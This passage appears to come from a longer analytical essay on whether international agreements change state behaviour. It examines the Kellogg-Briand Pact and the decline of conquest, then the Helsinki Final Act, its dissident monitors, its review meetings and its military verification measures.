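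The older law was less permissive than this suggests. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) cites a survey of earlier jurists' views on whether a right of conquest existed. British and American jurists thought it did, continental Europeans split evenly, and South Americans almost unanimously said it did not. Those who accepted the right meant that a conqueror gained authority over land it had already taken, not that it was free to start a war. European empires also took no colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914, though they brutally conquered non-European peoples.

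In the League Covenant of 1919, members had already promised to respect one another's territorial integrity, submit disputes for peaceful settlement and wait three months before going to war. The Pact added a general renunciation of war, with no waiting period after which war became lawful. It also bound the United States, which had stayed out of the League and so couldn't invoke the Covenant.

This mattered in Manchuria, the Chinese region that Japan invaded in September 1931. The following January, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States did "not intend to recognize any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by means contrary to the Pact. The League soon adopted this policy, known as the Stimson doctrine. In 1933 the League decided that Manchuria should return to Chinese sovereignty, and Japan left the organisation (Bradley 2018,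 a review of *The Internationalists*).

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that Stimson would not have refused recognition without the Pact. His note supports their claim, since it names the Pact as the reason. But Stimson could also cite the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which Japan, the United States and others had promised to respect China's territorial integrity, so Washington would probably have protested even without the Pact. The Pact turned a protest about China into a rule that could apply to any conquest.

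Non-recognition did not get Japan out of Manchuria, which it held until 1945. To see whether the Pact had worried Japanese leaders, a writer for Just Security, a law and policy forum, searched the secret diary of Kido Koichi, Emperor Hirohito's closest aide. During the 1931 crisis, Kido never mentioned the Pact or Japan breaking a promise. He worried about the unruly Japanese army and punishment by the League, and paid some attention to Stimson's statement. This was a quick check of one man's diary, but it fits the idea that the Pact mattered because other governments reacted to violations, rather than because the violators' leaders felt bound by their promise.

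Those reactions could harm a conqueror. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that a conqueror without recognised title may struggle to sell the resources of the land it holds, or even to get mail delivered there. But governments applied non-recognition unevenly. Bradley notes that Britain and France recognised Italy's conquests in Africa. Glennon objects more generally that a state may withhold recognition for any reason or for none, so non-recognition "connotes nothing". That is legally true, but the objection doesn't apply well to Manchuria, because Stimson gave his reason for withholding recognition.

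### Neutrality, Nuremberg and the UN Charter

Lawyers next used the Pact to justify helping the victims of aggression. Neutral states traditionally had to treat both sides of a war impartially, which made it legally awkward for the United States to arm Britain against Germany. In 1940 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht wrote to the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had destroyed the basis of this rule, because a state that started an unlawful war had no claim to impartial treatment. Jackson used the argument in a 1941 speech defending Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied the Allies. Glennon replies that many scholars think the First World War, the Spanish Civil War and the Covenant had already undermined neutrality. The Pact gave the Roosevelt administration a better legal case for helping Britain, but it probably did not determine the policy, because the administration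 had other strong reasons to help.

After the war, Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg and Tokyo used the Pact to argue that aggressive war was already unlawful when the defendants planned it. But the Pact did not make individuals liable. The Allies added individual liability in 1945 through the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, which made it a crime to wage a war of aggression or a war in violation of treaties. The political scientist John Mueller, writing in Jackson and colleagues' roundtable, thinks the victors would have held trials anyway and that the Pact supplied a convenient justification. He is probably right about the trials, but without the Pact or a similar treaty, the charge of crimes against peace would have been much harder to defend, because the defendants could have said more plausibly that the victors had invented the offence afterwards.

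The UN Charter of 1945 restated the rule in stronger terms. Hathaway and Shapiro trace this version back to the Stimson doctrine through the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Britain and the United States said they would seek no territorial gains. The Allies adopted those principles in a joint declaration in 1942. Glennon traces much of the UN's structure to the League Covenant, along with the key phrases of the UN Charter's ban on force, "territorial integrity" and "political independence", which come from Article 10. The drafters took from the Pact the principle that war is unlawful for everyone, with no waiting period. They also corrected several of its weaknesses by banning the threat and use of force as well as war, limiting self-defence to responses to armed attack, and giving the Security Council power to act.

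### What Hathaway and Shapiro counted

To test whether the change in the law changed how states behaved, Hathaway and Shapiro used the territorial records of Correlates of War, an academic project that codes wars and border changes since 1816. With 18 law students, they listed every transfer of territory between states from 1816 to 2014, more than 800 of them, and picked out those that took place during an armed conflict or through a lesser degree of force. They published the main results in the roundtable and in a Gulf News article, *Outlawing war, it actually worked*.

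| | 1816–1928 | 1929–1948 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | Slightly fewer | 0.26 |
| Area conquered per year (sq km) | 295,486 | Slightly less | 14,950 |
| Yearly risk to an average state | 1.33% | Not stated in either summary | 0.17% |

A state with a yearly risk of 1.33 per cent has about a 63 per cent chance of losing territory to a conqueror at least once in 75 years. At a yearly risk of 0.17 per cent, the chance is about 12 per cent. The risk to each state fell more steeply than the number of conquests, partly because there were many more states after 1948.

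Much depends on what counts as a conquest. According to Glennon, the count leaves out wars that an international organisation carried out or approved, wars of independence, wars in which the winner claimed no sovereignty over the land it occupied, and wars in which one side was completely vanquished. He says the excluded wars include North Vietnam's conquest of the South and the American invasions of Panama and Iraq.

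These exclusions apply to both periods, so they distort the trend only if the excluded kinds of war became more common, as some may have. Goettlich cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's argument that the ban on conquest encouraged states such as the United States to replace foreign governments instead of annexing their land. If so, part of the decline reflects a shift from annexation to replacing governments.

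Wertheim also objects that the signatories renounced war for any purpose, yet Hathaway and Shapiro judge the Pact by whether it stopped conquest, a word that doesn't appear in it. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that land was one of the main things states fought for, so making conquest less rewarding also removed a reason for war.

Glennon adds that wars did not become less deadly. In the Correlates of War data, the 47 interstate wars that began between 1820 and 1929 killed an average of about 224,000 people in battle, and the 48 that began between 1930 and 2004 killed an average of about 449,000. But the Second World War accounts for 16.6 million of the 21.5 million deaths in the later period, and without it the later average is about 104,000. Removing the First World War would lower the earlier average too. These averages are poor evidence for either side because one or two wars dominate them.

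### Too early and too late

The timing is a bigger problem for their account, which treats 1928 as the decisive year. Conquest had almost stopped several years earlier, and it did not decline for good until after 1945.

The historian Nicholas Mulder re-examined the same data in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*. Imperial powers conquered about 6 million square kilometres in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. Those three decades account for roughly two-thirds of Hathaway and Shapiro's total for 1816–1928, so the average for the whole period is a poor guide to the years just before the Pact. Between March 1921 and April 1928, Mulder found only two transfers by force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. Together they covered about 2,850 square kilometres, or roughly 400 a year, which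 is far below the average after 1948.

Seven quiet years are too few to establish a trend, and large conquests resumed in the 1930s, but by then governments had signed the Pact. Mulder concludes that the League has at least as good a claim as the Pact to have ended conquest. He also argues that the great powers signed because the existing order suited them, so the selection problem applies here too.

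In other data, the change comes after 1945. Goettlich reproduces figures from the political scientist Mark Zacher, who counted wars over territory and how many of them led to its redistribution.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The share of territorial conflicts that ended in redistribution was highest in the period that contains both the Covenant and the Pact. The change after 1945 also differs from the one Hathaway and Shapiro describe. In Zacher's data, conflicts that redistributed territory were about as frequent after 1945 as in the nineteenth century, at roughly one every five years. States kept fighting over land, but a much smaller share of those conflicts redistributed any.

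Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the Pact began a process that took two decades and a world war to complete. Their best evidence is the settlement of 1945. The Allies returned Manchuria to China, freed Ethiopia and undid Germany's conquests in Europe, and the United States, Britain and France took almost no territory. The Soviet Union did take territory, which the others treated as a regrettable exception. In their data, the conquests that were reversed go back to 1928, well before the war began.

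Glennon responds that the Axis powers gave up their conquests because they lost the war. Defeat explains why Germany and Japan surrendered land, but not why three of the victors declined to keep it, when earlier victors often had kept the land they took. Their restraint is therefore evidence that the rule had changed.

The evidence that the change dates from 1928 is much weaker. Almost no state conquered territory between 1921 and 1928, so a rule that reversed conquests back to 1923 would have produced nearly the same map. Japan also lost Taiwan and Korea, which it had taken before the Pact, in 1895 and 1910.

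### Nuclear weapons, trade and American power

Conquest may have declined for reasons unrelated to law. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers extremely dangerous. Trade gave states another way to obtain what they had once seized, and Mulder notes that conquest resumed when world trade collapsed in the 1930s. Democracies became more common and colonial empires broke up. The United States, the strongest power after 1945, generally opposed annexation by others. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves write that the system depends on American willingness to maintain it, though Mueller thinks the decline would have happened without American help.

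In their article, Hathaway and Shapiro accept that nuclear weapons and trade mattered, but call these explanations incomplete. Nuclear powers use their weapons to deter attack rather than to take land, which Hathaway and Shapiro say already assumes that might no longer makes right. They also argue that trade replaced conquest partly because conquests no longer "stick". This reply makes their theory hard to test, because it allows any other cause of peace to be counted as an effect of the Pact. A nuclear power may also refrain from conquest simply because the country it would attack has nuclear-armed allies.

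They have a better reply to Daniel Gorman, a historian in the roundtable, who suggests that states lost interest in their neighbours' land as they learned to govern their own more efficiently. If conquest had merely become unprofitable, they say, other governments would have been puzzled when Russia took Crimea in 2014, but those governments were outraged and imposed sanctions. This reaction shows that governments now regard conquest as unlawful, but it doesn't show that the law made conquest rare.

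Mueller offers the simplest alternative explanation, that the First World War turned Europeans against war and the Pact codified a norm that already existed. He thinks the world would have turned out much the same without the Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that revulsion against war was not enough without a change in the law. They also argue that the Pact could be a cause even if the outcome would have been the same without it. When two fires burn down a house, each is a cause, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

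That may be a good account of causation, but it doesn't show what difference the Pact made. They themselves think it highly likely that, without the Pact, states would have restricted war by law in some other way at some later time. Their claim is then mainly that the Pact brought the rule sooner and gave Stimson a text to cite in 1932. This is more modest than the claim that the Pact "remade the world", and the evidence supports it much better.

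*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) casts doubt on how widely the post-war norm has protected states. Earlier research found that states became less likely to lose their independent existence after 1945, but the study could not replicate this finding when it left out the developed world. In the developing world, survival improved only for "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without being recognised as states, although the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states.

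### The seizures that the count leaves out

Records of territorial change are also limited because they omit failed attempts to seize land. If states kept trying but failed more often, the records would show a decline even though aggression had not decreased. Pezeshk, a political scientist who commented on Hathaway and Shapiro's article when it appeared, relayed this criticism from Dan Altman, a specialist on conquest. Pezeshk also noted that an earlier study by Paul Hensel and two co-authors included failed attempts and still linked the decline to norms about territory. In their 2019 reply to critics, Hathaway and Shapiro answered four other challenges but did not address this one.

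Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, built a dataset of conquest attempts and found that attempts to take whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier scholars had realised. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it.

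Altman calls this strategy the fait accompli. The attacker takes the land before anyone can respond, and the victim must then either accept the loss or start a fight to recover it. Attackers increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim is likely to accept the loss. Seizures of such places have not declined, although one would expect even easy, bloodless seizures to decline if governments were obeying a rule against taking land. Altman concludes that states are constrained from aggression that is likely to lead to war, not from changing borders. He sees the decline of large conquests as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause.

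This reverses Hathaway and Shapiro's argument, in which states fought less because conquest no longer benefited them. It also fits the Pact's text well, since the parties renounced war and never mentioned land. But Altman's evidence doesn't show why war declined. The Pact, nuclear weapons and memories of two world wars may each have contributed.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). This rate is not directly comparable with Hathaway and Shapiro's 0.26 successful conquests a year after 1948, because it includes failures, small seizures and the interwar years, but the gap shows how much the count depends on the definition. The book also finds that many wars since 1945 began as an attempted fait accompli, when a government misjudged its opponent and thought it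 could take a piece of land without a fight.

The land is often not worth much. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither its material value nor its ethnic make-up can explain most escalations since 1945. They find that governments and officers more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", often to advance military careers. The book likewise points to image, domestic politics and ambitious officers. Non-recognition withholds legal title, so it is a weak deterrent to people who mainly want prestige or promotion.

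Governments also refuse recognition less consistently than the Stimson doctrine implies. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009), a preliminary study of about 20 conquests since the UN Charter, found that UN bodies condemned fewer than a third of them. Open acceptance was as common as condemnation, and included the conquests of Tibet and South Vietnam. The Jerusalem Center, the Israeli institute that published the summary, has an interest in this question because Israel holds land it took in war. Individual governments can withhold recognition without a UN vote. Still, a state planning a small seizure would not necessarily face a hostile response.

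### Ukraine and the norm today

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was close to Altman's pattern. It was quick and cost few lives, and Moscow seems to have hoped to avoid a larger war. Nearly every state refused to recognise the annexation. Mueller wrote in 2019 that the seizure looked increasingly like "an opportunistic one-off". In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and declared four more regions annexed. The UN General Assembly rejected those annexations by 143 votes to 5. RUSI's *Four Years On* observes that by January 2026 the war had lasted longer than the Soviet Union's war against Nazi Germany.

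Analysts disagree about whether Russia is fighting mainly for land. *Ukrainian Villages Are a Bigger Prize for Putin* (Pertsev, 2026) argues that Putin wants territory for its own sake, not as a bargaining chip. George Beebe of the Quincy Institute, quoted by Russia Matters, sees the war as a geopolitical clash with the United States and NATO, "not fundamentally a war of territorial aggrandizement". If Pertsev is right, the expectation that nobody would recognise Russia's gains failed to deter a state that wanted them. Non-recognition was never likely to deter the kind of war Beebe describes. Either way, Russia broke the rule states made in 1928, which forbids war whatever its purpose.

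The norm has had more influence on how other governments respond, but that influence is weakening too. Goettlich notes that the American president has threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal, and that Washington has become less insistent on refusing to recognise conquests. The United States had already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019, 52 years after Israel captured it from Syria. In 2026, negotiators in American-led talks considered having Ukraine give up territory to Russia, according to Just Security's article collection *territorial integrity*.

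Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the rule rather than abandon it, since earlier generations also restricted conquest selectively. They could do this by separating control of territory from legal title to it. According to Responsible Statecraft, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said that his country would not legally acknowledge Russia's hold on Crimea but could not sacrifice tens of thousands of people to retake it. A settlement on these terms would leave Russia with control but not title, much as Stimson's policy left Japan in Manchuria. If Ukraine instead signed the land away under military pressure and other governments recognised the transfer, conquest would again give the winner title.

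## The Helsinki Final Act and promises that citizens can invoke

After 1975, Soviet and East European citizens cited the Helsinki Final Act against their own governments, whereas Henry Stimson had cited the Kellogg-Briand Pact against a foreign one. Many of these citizens went to prison for it. Communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe fourteen years after the signing, and historians still disagree about how much the Act had to do with it.

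### The bargain of 1975

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954, alarmed that West Germany might join NATO, and revived the idea in 1966. According to Fry's *The Helsinki Process* (1993), a history from the US National Defense University's press, Soviet leaders hoped the West would accept the frontiers of Central and Eastern Europe, which Soviet conquests had partly created. They also hoped to manage Eastern Europe's growing contacts with the West. Their allies needed trade and technology that the stagnant Soviet economy couldn't supply, and leaving those needs unmet risked unrest.

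NATO governments set conditions, asking for settlements over Berlin and between the two Germanys, which they had by the end of 1972, and for "freer movement of people, ideas and information". West Europeans cared most about this last point. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, was ready to give up a strong American position at the conference in return for Soviet concessions in arms talks, which he considered more important.

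The negotiations took about two years. Once the West had accepted that frontiers were inviolable, the Soviets gave way on contacts between people. John Maresca, one of the American negotiators, thought that junior Western diplomats had worn the Soviets down by arguing over the exact choice of adjectives. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that Western governments would soon forget what such junior officials had agreed.

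Delegates sorted their proposals into "baskets", and the sections of the Final Act are still called that. The first contains the ten principles and the military measures, the second covers trade and science, and the third covers divided families, travel, journalism and culture. Each side got something it could use against the other. Principle III makes frontiers inviolable, but Principle I allows states to change them "by peaceful means and by agreement", which left open the reunification of Germany. Principle VI forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs, and Principle VII requires respect for human rights. The negotiators gave all ten principles equal weight, so they didn't settle which should prevail when Principles VI and VII conflicted.

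According to LeBlanc (2002), a review of political scientist Daniel Thomas's book on the Act, most observers assumed that the principle of non-intervention would prevail over the Act's human rights commitments. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, seems to have shared this assumption. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified files, he believed he had an understanding with Washington that the Act meant fixed borders and no interference. He also had a precedent for ignoring the rest, since Stalin had signed a declaration on liberated Europe at Yalta in 1945 and then disregarded it.

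Western governments had good reason to avoid a treaty. Critics in the United States accused President Gerald Ford of accepting the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a Wall Street Journal headline read "Jerry, Don't Go." Ford replied that the United States had never recognised the annexation and was not doing so now. He would have found this harder to argue if the Act had been a ratified treaty on Europe's frontiers, which would also have needed the Senate's consent. A political agreement suited Moscow too, because it brought public acceptance of the frontiers without a new legal duty towards Soviet citizens.

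### How citizens used the text

Eastern newspapers printed the Act, as their governments had promised, and millions of people learned what those governments had signed. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small group of activists founded what became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. The group reported on Soviet compliance with the Act. By the time the police arrested Orlov early in 1977, it had issued 19 reports on subjects such as religious freedom, divided families and national minorities. Similar groups formed in Lithuania, Ukraine, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, about 300 people signed Charter 77, which compared the government's laws and international promises with its conduct.

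The first wave of Soviet dissent began around 1965, a decade before the Act, and peaked in 1968 with protests against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Act gave dissidents a text that their government had published and celebrated as an achievement, which made it awkward for officials to treat quoting it as subversive. The 34 other governments that had signed it could also ask whether the Soviet Union was complying.

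Orlov saw the value of this early. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, reported in a memo to the Soviet leadership that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat to have Washington use the group's information "at the level of governments and heads of states". Orlov was thinking of the first follow-up meeting, due in Belgrade in 1977. Andropov added that the KGB was already taking measures to compromise the group's members and end their work.

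Members of the US Congress had begun to listen to Soviet dissidents before the Moscow group existed. Less than a month after the signing, dissidents and Jewish activists besieged a congressional delegation in Moscow with appeals for help. The Final Act provided for no permanent monitor, so in June 1976 Congress created a commission of legislators and officials to track how the signatories carried it out. Kissinger objected that the commission encroached on the president's control of foreign policy, and Ford signed the law in private, without the press.

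Private groups supplied much of the detail, and *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes how they obtained it. Helsinki Watch, which started in New York with $400,000 from the Ford Foundation, relied on documents that the Eastern monitors sent out, interviews with recent emigrants, and its own visits. Its director, Jeri Laber, met the Moscow group in Sakharov's apartment in September 1979. On trips to Eastern Europe she gave her occupation as "housewife" and kept her notes rolled up in her coat pockets in case the police searched her suitcase.

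Helsinki Watch used this material in research reports for diplomats and in articles and photographs for the public. The cover of one report paired a picture of Orlov smiling shortly before his arrest with one of him looking weary in exile seven years later. In 1982 Helsinki Watch helped set up an international federation of Helsinki groups, which lobbied Western and neutral delegations at the follow-up meetings.

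### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The follow-up meetings were a compromise. According to a briefing paper in the Ford Library, the negotiators had argued over how permanent and institutional the arrangements should be. They settled on a single review meeting, which would decide whether to hold more. Fry thinks this may have been the most important decision of the conference, and the later history supports him, because the review meeting gave the monitors a date to work towards and an audience.

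At Belgrade, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, named persecuted activists and the countries responsible. The Soviet delegate called this interference and threatened to break up the meeting. When that failed to stop the criticism, the Soviets criticised the United States for unemployment and racial discrimination. This was a tactical mistake, because they were accepting in practice that signatories could hold one another to account. Otherwise, the meeting achieved little. Delegates considered more than 90 proposals and adopted none, and the head of the Swiss delegation rated the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

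The Madrid meeting opened in November 1980 and lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the winter before, and in December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Western delegates refused to carry on normal negotiations, and at one point the meeting adjourned for eight months. The American delegation alone raised 60 individual cases in the first weeks. The final document added some precise promises, such as deciding applications for family reunification within six months and letting people reapply after a refusal.

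Moscow accepted these promises partly because it wanted the Madrid meeting to approve a conference on military security in Europe. Western governments would agree to the conference only alongside new commitments on human rights, and they insisted on the same link at the next meeting, in Vienna. They could base their complaints on the Act, and they had some leverage because Moscow wanted further agreements.

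The Vienna meeting opened in November 1986. A month later Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow group, died in prison. Some neutral governments responded by angrily criticising the Soviet Union by name for the first time. The following week Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since 1985, telephoned Sakharov to say that his seven years of banishment were over. Fry suggests that Gorbachev may have wanted to soften the criticism. In the closing document of January 1989, governments promised to respect the rights of Helsinki monitors and to stop jamming foreign radio. Romania did not block the document but announced that it would not carry out the parts it disliked.

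### Arrests, emigration and releases

Governments sometimes made small concessions because a meeting was approaching. Before the Belgrade meeting, Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from an average of about 1,150 a month in 1976 to about 1,800, and Czechoslovakia resolved 13 of 20 outstanding American cases involving separated children. These are among the Act's clearest short-run effects, because their timing is hard to explain otherwise.

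The monitors were treated far worse. In December 1975 Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union held 860 political prisoners, and that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment", which meant summoning them, warning them and keeping a file on them for future use (National Security Archive, *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary*, 2016). He concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought.

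Even so, the KGB arrested unusually few activists in 1975 and 1976. The files suggest it feared that arrests would harm détente, the easing of tension with the West, and embarrass the communist parties of Western Europe. By 1977 the leadership saw more danger in the movement and less benefit in détente, and ordered a crackdown. Arrests and sentences rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983. A court gave Orlov seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The police arrested or drove into exile every founding member of the Moscow group, which disbanded in September 1982. *The KGB*, a Time magazine report from those years, described the Soviet democratic movement as "all but crushed", and in 1985 the CIA judged that the authorities had "effectively repressed" open dissent.

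In the model of repeated promises applied earlier to the Outer Space Treaty, a government keeps its word as long as it would lose enough cooperation by breaking it. The Soviet leadership behaved much like this, showing restraint while it was benefiting from détente and abandoning that restraint when it no longer was.

Emigration followed a similar pattern. The totals below come from yearly figures that Fry reproduces from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group.

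| Years | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1971–1975 | 113,285 |
| 1976–1980 | 132,652 |
| 1981–1985 | 15,485 |
| 1986–1987 | 9,069 |

Relations with the United States explain the swings in emigration much better than the text of the Act does. Only 17 per cent more people emigrated in the five years after 1975 than in the five years before. Emigration had reached 34,733 in 1973, two years before the Act. It peaked at 51,320 in 1979, the year of the SALT II arms treaty, and fell to its lowest point, 896, in 1984. The promise on family reunification stayed in force throughout, and the Madrid meeting had strengthened it shortly before that low.

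Releases came only under Gorbachev. Orlov left for the United States in October 1986, as part of a deal over a spy scandal before the Reykjavik summit. By March 1988 the Soviet authorities had freed about 300 political prisoners, but they still held about as many, including 13 Helsinki monitors. In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled Orlov's conviction. It found that he had criticised officials for "noncompliance with specific points of international agreements on human rights", and that this was no crime, as he had argued in 1976.

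### Did the Act help end communist rule?

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, makes the best-known case that the Helsinki Final Act changed state behaviour. He argues that it changed what East and West negotiated about and gave scattered opponents of communist governments a common platform. In his account, their movements then made one-party rule harder to sustain and so contributed to the largely peaceful revolutions of 1989. He accepts that other causes mattered but contends that the Act's norms contributed directly.

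The historian Sarah Snyder puts more weight on people than on norms. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) describes a network that connected Eastern monitors to Western governments through Western campaigners, and made human rights a central subject of East-West diplomacy. She calls the activists the "36th player" at a conference of 35 states. On her account, the text might have achieved very little without such a network. The first years after the signing support this view, since Western governments took up individual cases mainly after activists had brought them.

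Other writers think both accounts give human rights too much credit. *Human Rights as Myth and History* (2015) calls it "mythology" that communism fell because human rights consciousness spread. Commentators who believed this expected the Arab Spring to succeed in the same way, but in Egypt a military dictatorship returned. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, is more sympathetic to the Act but writes that it "did not cause the end of communist rule". In the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, he points to economies in terminal decline, which Western loans and technology could not rescue, and to Solidarity, the Polish trade union that united dissidents with shipyard and factory workers in 1980. He thinks the Act may have accelerated trends already under way.

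Gorbachev's own decisions are the other main rival explanation. Bloed (2023), a former Helsinki campaigner reviewing Snyder's book, largely accepts her argument but thinks she slightly overestimates the activists' influence on Moscow. For example, she attributes the Soviet proposal for a human rights conference in Moscow partly to Western groups. Bloed remembers it as a huge surprise to Western delegations, and activists couldn't agree whether it was a trick. He also notes that, according to Snyder's own book, the new Soviet leaders had decided for themselves that the country's development required a change in human rights policy.

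The timing favours these critics. Before the Act, Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1981, with Solidarity at its height, Moscow massed troops near Poland and the Polish government imposed martial law. In 1989, Gorbachev let communist governments fall. The Act was in force both times, so it can't explain the difference, but a change of leader and eight more years of economic decline can.

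One-party rule also ended in two communist states that did not sign the Act in 1975. Albania was the only communist state in Europe that refused to take part, and its communists had lost power by 1992. Mongolia, a Soviet client in Asia, didn't join the Helsinki process until 2012, but its ruling party gave up its monopoly of power in 1990. Both may have been following their neighbours, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that dependence on a collapsing Soviet system, or closeness to it, mattered more than signing the Act.

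Thomas and Snyder have better evidence on how communist rule ended than on why it ended. *Human Rights and the End of the Cold War* (2021), a study of Poland, argues that activists' fame as defenders of human rights gave them the authority to negotiate with the government at the round table of 1989. Those talks triggered the collapse, though by accident. The committee that organised Poland's first Helsinki group had also helped to form Solidarity. But it began by defending workers and took up Helsinki monitoring later, so it would probably have existed without the Final Act.

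Soviet records could help settle whether the Act changed Soviet behaviour if they showed officials changing a decision because of it, but they offer only hints. Andropov wrote his 1975 report after French and Italian communists had criticised Soviet abuses. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, heard about the report and wrote in his diary that its figures astonished him. Foreign criticism therefore brought the facts to at least one future reformer, though this doesn't show that the criticism made him a reformer.

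Communist rule in Europe would very likely have ended without the Final Act. The Act's most plausible contribution is that, when Soviet policy changed, communist governments faced organised, well-known opponents whose moderate demands they had already accepted on paper. This may have helped to keep the transitions peaceful, but that effect depended on a change in Moscow that the Act didn't produce.

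### Notice of military exercises

The military measures are easier to judge because other governments could see whether a large exercise had taken place and whether anyone had announced it. On Soviet territory, the promise to announce large manoeuvres in advance applied only within 250 kilometres of the border.

Governments mostly kept this promise. Fry reports that the reviews at Belgrade and Madrid found that states on both sides had met their obligations, even as the same delegates traded accusations about human rights. At least one case was disputed. In 1981 the Soviet Union held Zapad, an exercise of about 100,000 troops that Fry describes as meant to intimidate Poland. The Reagan administration later called the Soviet notice inadequate because it left out the number of troops.

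The good compliance record is unsurprising, since a government gains little by hiding an exercise that satellites will probably see anyway. The rule also left governments free to hold whatever exercises they liked, and Zapad would have been just as threatening with full notice. Governments did comply, but the rule probably had little effect on military behaviour.

Negotiators returned to these rules in Stockholm in January 1984. NATO proposed exchanges of information, earlier notice and inspections, and rejected "unverifiable declarations of good intent". The Soviet Union mostly offered declarations, including a treaty on the non-use of force and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and accused NATO of wanting to spy. President Reagan offered to discuss non-use of force if Moscow accepted concrete measures in return. The talks made little progress until Gorbachev took power in March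 1985. In August 1986 the Soviets accepted inspection from the air, and on the last day of the conference the delegates stopped the clock and kept negotiating through the weekend.

| | Final Act (1975) | Stockholm document (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Threshold for ground exercises | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Host must invite them above 17,000 troops |
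| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Largest exercises | No further rule | Announced a year ahead above 40,000 troops, two years ahead above 75,000 |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal; at most three a year in any one state |

The Soviet Union had never before agreed to let foreigners verify military activities on its own territory. American inspectors tested the promise in late August 1987, when they spent 48 hours at an exercise near Minsk and found that its purpose matched the Soviet announcement. Soviet inspectors visited NATO exercises in Turkey and West Germany that October, and by the spring of 1989 the two alliances had inspected as many as 20 exercises between them.

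The Stockholm document included intrusive verification even though, like the Final Act, it was politically rather than legally binding. As with the human rights provisions, the Act supplied a forum and initial rules that delegates could tighten, but the major change came when a new Soviet leader wanted it.

### The Act after the invasion of Ukraine

The Helsinki process became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 members. At a 1991 meeting in Moscow, its members declared that human rights commitments "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the state concerned". On paper, this settled the conflict between Principles VI and VII.

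Bond judged in July 2025 that President Putin had violated all ten Helsinki principles and had gone back to calling criticism of human rights abuses interference. Russia has also refused to allow inspections of its military activity and has not cooperated with experts investigating abuses in occupied Ukraine. Russian citizens now have less scope to invoke the Act. In January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the dissolution of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had revived in 1989.

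The fiftieth anniversary was subdued. Finland's president had proposed marking it with a summit "in the spirit of Helsinki", but the 2022 invasion of Ukraine ended that idea (*The Helsinki + 50 commemoration (30 July-1 August 2025)*, by the Austrian institute oiip). Instead, more than a thousand people attended a commemorative conference in Helsinki (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Golden Jubilee of Helsinki Final Act Commemorated Amid War in Ukraine*).

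Assessments differ over how much the OSCE itself is to blame for the failure. SCEEUS's *The OSCE 50 Years*, from a Swedish research centre, blames the consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the organisation referred to the "conflict in and around Ukraine" without naming an aggressor. Bond holds Russia mainly responsible but also criticises Western governments for being keen to send OSCE missions to post-communist countries while keeping the organisation out of Northern Ireland. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act* is more favourable, noting that the OSCE, though severely damaged, still works on conflict prevention and elections.

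Friesendorf (2025), in *The Helsinki Final Act at Fifty*, accepts that the Act was pivotal in the Cold War but warns that analogies with it can mislead. One reason, according to Bond in GZERO Media's *Can this Cold War agreement broker peace between Russia and the West?*, is that the Act guided governments that had already decided to reduce tension and was never a tool for managing an active war. He still wants to keep the Act, because he expects that Russia and the West will eventually look for ways to manage their conflicts again and would otherwise have to invent something very similar.

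## The Biological Weapons Convention and cheating that cannot be seen

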